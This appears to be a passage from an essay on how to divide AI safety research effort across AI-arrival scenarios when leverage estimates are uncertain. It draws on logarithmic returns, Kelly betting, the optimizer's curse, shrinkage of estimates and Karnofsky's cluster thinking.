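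### Logarithmic returns

In a simple model of diminishing returns, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that fields with many different problems behave roughly this way. Suppose a field has about as many problems that take ten years to solve as problems that take one, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average. If people solve the easy problems first, the ten-year batch then takes ten times as much effort as the one-year batch and yields about the same benefit.

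Returns are still roughly logarithmic even if people can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt modelled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the return on the next unit fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. The approximation is less accurate near the beginning and end of a field, and it fails if one discovery is worth far more than the rest. This could be the case in safety research for a particular scenario if a single breakthrough would solve most of the problem.

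Let s be a scenario's leverage-weighted share and x its share of the budget. With logarithmic returns, the planner maximises

s₁ ln x₁ + s₂ ln x₂ + … + sₙ ln xₙ, where the x's add up to 1

The best division gives each scenario a share of the budget, x, equal to its leverage-weighted share, s. At that division, moving a little effort from one scenario to another gains nothing, so s/x is the same for all scenarios. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so this ratio must be 1.

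Levin's shares can therefore serve directly as a budget. After a correction with a weight of 0.5, the period before 2029 still gets the largest share, but it loses 16 percentage points, mostly to the period after 2036.

If returns diminish more slowly, the best budget is more concentrated and the correction moves more of it. Suppose the return on the next unit of effort is inversely proportional to the square root of effort, rather than to effort itself. The best budget is then proportional to the squares of the shares, so the first period gets 63% before the correction and 30% after it.

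### The cost of using the wrong multipliers

Gamblers face the same mathematics when they spread their money over all the horses in a race. Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, describe J. L. Kelly's 1956 result that, over many races, the money grows fastest if the share bet on each horse equals its chance of winning. A gambler's logarithms come from reinvesting the winnings, whereas a planner's come from diminishing returns, but the penalty for using the wrong shares has the same form:

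loss = s₁ ln(s₁/x₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/x₂) + … + sₙ ln(sₙ/xₙ)

The table applies this formula to Levin's four periods. The columns give the loss if the multipliers of 3 and 1/3 are right, and the loss if all periods have equal leverage.

| How the planner treats the multipliers | Loss if they are right | Loss if leverage is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Takes them at face value | 0 | 0.31 |
| Shrinks them with a weight of 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
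| Ignores them | 0.30 | 0 |

Doubling the whole budget adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on this scale, so planners can express a loss as an equivalent budget cut. A loss of 0.3 is as bad as cutting the budget by about a quarter, and a loss of 0.07 or 0.08 is as bad as cutting it by about 7%.

Shrinking halfway does well because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. A weight of 0.5 halves the error in the logarithms of the multipliers in both cases, which cuts the loss to about a quarter. The essay *concave and convex altruism* makes the related point that under diminishing returns, a small change in an estimate never causes a large change in the best division of resources.

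With constant returns, shrinking the estimates halfway offers no such protection, because the planner still puts all effort into the period before 2029. If leverage is really equal across periods, that period is worth 15 points and the period after 2036 is worth 40, so the planner loses more than 60% of the achievable value.

The table doesn't cover the possibility that Levin's multipliers are too close to 1. If the true multipliers were 9 and 1/9, taking Levin's figures at face value would waste the equivalent of 18% of the budget, and shrinking them halfway would waste 39%.

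A planner can't find the mistake by checking the budget against the same multipliers. Sharma (2026) proves in *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* that an investor whose beliefs would justify the wrong portfolio expects it to outperform the best one. Similarly, a planner who takes Levin's multipliers at face value expects to beat an equal-leverage budget by 0.30, but falls short of it by 0.31 if leverage is really equal.

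### One person's effort and the whole field's

The best shares describe everyone's combined effort. A single researcher adds too little to change the returns noticeably, so their extra work should go wherever current effort is proportionally furthest below its best share. In Multiplier, Levin suspects that the AI safety field's actual division of effort may not be far from the uncorrected shares. If it matched them exactly, and the shares at a weight of 0.5 were right, another year of work would achieve three times as much after 2036 as before 2029. A correction can therefore change what an individual should do even if the same period still deserves the largest share of the total.

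This calculation requires leverage to mean the gain from a given percentage increase in effort. Levin's multipliers seem to measure the gain from one person's work, and they partly reflect neglectedness, which logarithmic returns already include. Suppose two equally important scenarios would benefit equally from a doubling of effort, but the later one will attract three times as many people. One more person then achieves three times as much in the early scenario. A planner who divided the whole field's effort in that ratio would give the early scenario 75%, when the best division is half and half. Levin's shares may therefore give early periods too much of the field's budget even if the multipliers are right for an individual.

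People also differ in what they can do. Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI developers and in key government roles should focus more on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. An estimate that early scenarios have three times the leverage may therefore not apply to a student.

Returns can also increase with effort. A new research institute may achieve little until it has enough staff to train others. On the logistic success curve, the chance of success in a nearly hopeless world could grow with the square of effort, so doubling the effort would quadruple the chance. Concentrating on one scenario is then better than spreading effort over several, and people have to coordinate, because ten half-funded institutes may be worth less than five fully funded ones. *concave and convex altruism* notes that errors matter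 more in such cases, since a borderline project deserves either nothing or a large investment. Slightly overestimating a multiplier could therefore redirect an entire budget.

### Spreading effort does not remove the curse

titotal tested whether planners could avoid the optimizer's curse by supporting several of the top options. The test used 30 simulated charities and divided the money equally among those with the highest estimates. Funding more charities reduced the overestimate but also saved fewer lives. When all the estimates were equally uncertain, funding only the top charity worked best.

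If charities' true effects have a spread of 100 lives per million dollars and the errors in their estimates have a spread of 200, the top charity appears to save about 457 lives per million dollars but really saves about 91. The top three appear to save 374 on average but really save 75. The overestimate is smaller for the top three (299 lives, compared with 366 for the top charity), but their estimates are still five times too high.

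Dividing the money helped in one version, where one charity had ten times the uncertainty of the others and the evaluator didn't know which one. The other charities in the portfolio limited the damage when that one ranked first. But when the charities' error spreads rose evenly from 1 to 200, dividing the money again saved fewer lives.

These simulations assume constant returns, so they aren't evidence against dividing effort when returns diminish. They show that a planner still has to correct the estimates before dividing effort, because five overestimated scenarios can make AI safety look better than another cause just as one can.

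### What better estimates are worth

Reducing the errors improves the choice itself. In another of titotal's experiments, cutting the error spread from 200 to 50 raised the real effect of the top-ranked charity from 85 to 181 lives per million dollars. A funder with $100 million could spend up to $53 million on the better research and still save as many lives, because the remaining $47 million would save about 2.1 times as many lives per dollar. titotal doesn't recommend spending that much in reality, where the simulation's assumptions may not hold.

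The gain is smaller for a handful of scenarios. Suppose five scenarios are equally probable, real leverage typically varies by a factor of three, and returns are constant. If estimates are typically off by a factor of four, the top-ranked scenario has, on average, about 3.6 times the median leverage. Reducing the typical error to a factor of two raises that to about 4.3. It would be worth devoting up to about a sixth of the total effort to this improvement, which is still far more than most people put into a rough guess.

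Averaging several people's estimates can reduce error. If four people are each typically off by a factor of four and their errors are independent, the geometric mean of their estimates is typically off by a factor of two. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is off by a factor of three, and even an unlimited number of people with equally correlated errors would only reduce that to 2.7. Planners should therefore write down their estimates before they talk to each other, as the researchers in TASTE did with their scores.

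Another way is to examine the leading scenario again, since its estimate is the most likely to be too high. But checking only the leader can unfairly favour the runner-up. Suppose two equally probable scenarios have estimated multipliers of 10 and 8, and an independent second estimate puts the first at 4. Averaging the logarithms lowers the first to 6.3, so the second now appears to lead, but only because nobody has checked it. If real leverage and each estimate's error vary by a factor of three, the corrected means are 4.2 for the first scenario and 3.8 for the second, so the first should stay ahead. The planner would still do well to check the second before committing much effort to either.

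### Limiting the weight of one model

Shrinkage needs a prior and an error spread, and planners may doubt both. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky proposes cluster thinking, which requires neither. In sequence thinking, a planner combines best guesses for each quantity in a single model and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, the planner considers what several models or rules of thumb would recommend, then weighs each recommendation by how likely it is to survive further investigation. Under cluster thinking, a very uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than an argument that it is 10 times as good.

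A planner would weigh a leverage calculation alongside other evidence, such as expert opinion and the record of similar projects. Karnofsky argues that one missing or badly estimated quantity can ruin a long calculation. He adds that successful forecasting systems combine several models, and that if one model's answer differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, that model would probably contain a coding error.

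A reader of titotal's charity post replied that this evidence is about averaging predictions, whereas Karnofsky recommends weighing decisions. Averaging the models' predictions and then maximising expected value doesn't cap the influence of an extreme prediction. In a constructed example, a planner gives a 20% probability to an early world and 80% to a later one. The planner has 90% confidence in a model where both worlds have equal leverage and 10% in a model where the early world has 100 times as much.

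| How the planner combines the models | Early world's budget share, extreme model says 100 | Extreme model says 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the multipliers, then divides the budget | 73% | 96% |
| Divides the budget under each model, then averages the budgets | 28% | 28% |

Averaging the budgets limits each model's influence, because a model with 10% of the planner's confidence can never determine more than 10% of the spending. But this limit is harmful if the extreme model is right. With logarithmic returns and a true multiplier of 100, giving the early world 28% of the budget is as bad as losing two thirds of the whole budget.

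In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Robert Wiblin said he expected cluster thinking to fail less often than sequence thinking, but to fail where the stakes are highest, so it could improve the typical outcome and still lower the average one. Karnofsky disagreed that cluster thinking helps only the typical outcome, and said that both styles approximate an ideal he can't fully describe. He prefers sequence thinking for generating ideas and cluster thinking for the final choice.

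Disagreement between models can also be useful evidence. Commenting on the same post, Owen Cotton-Barratt recommended rechecking the assumptions when models give very different answers. Carl Shulman suggested that such differences likely arise because people imagine the best possible project for one cause and an ordinary project for another. A planner who gets a multiplier of 100 should check whether the calculation compares a brilliant plan for the early world with a routine one for the later world.

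### Hedging across arrival dates

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) applies similar caution to probabilities. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society put somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks that people already working on AI safety do this and may be overdoing it. One reader disagreed, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI arrives soon.

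Hedging is easier when the same work helps in more than one scenario. Suppose work aimed at the early world keeps a fraction k of its value in the later one, while work aimed at the later world is useless in the early one. With logarithmic returns, the early world's best budget share is

s / (1 − k)

up to a maximum of 100%. If k is 0.5, the share doubles. Treating Levin's three later periods as one world, the budget for work aimed at the period before 2029 rises from 44% to 87% with the uncorrected multipliers, and from 28% to 55% at a weight of 0.5. Greenblatt's claim that early work transfers better could therefore justify a strong focus on early scenarios even after a large correction to leverage. In reality some later work also helps early on, which would reduce these figures.

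Slow projects are harder to fit into a hedge. Ord estimates that a book keeps 80% of its value even though it takes about five years to have a real effect, but this assumes that early and late worlds have equal leverage. If the early world, which has a one-in-five probability, has three times the leverage, the book keeps only 0.8/(0.2 × 3 + 0.8) = 57% of its value compared with work that helps whenever AI arrives. With a weight of 0.5, the multiplier falls to 1.7 and the book keeps 70%.

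The book must be 1.75 times as good as the alternative to be worth writing under the uncorrected multiplier, but only 1.4 times as good under the corrected one. Ord notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.
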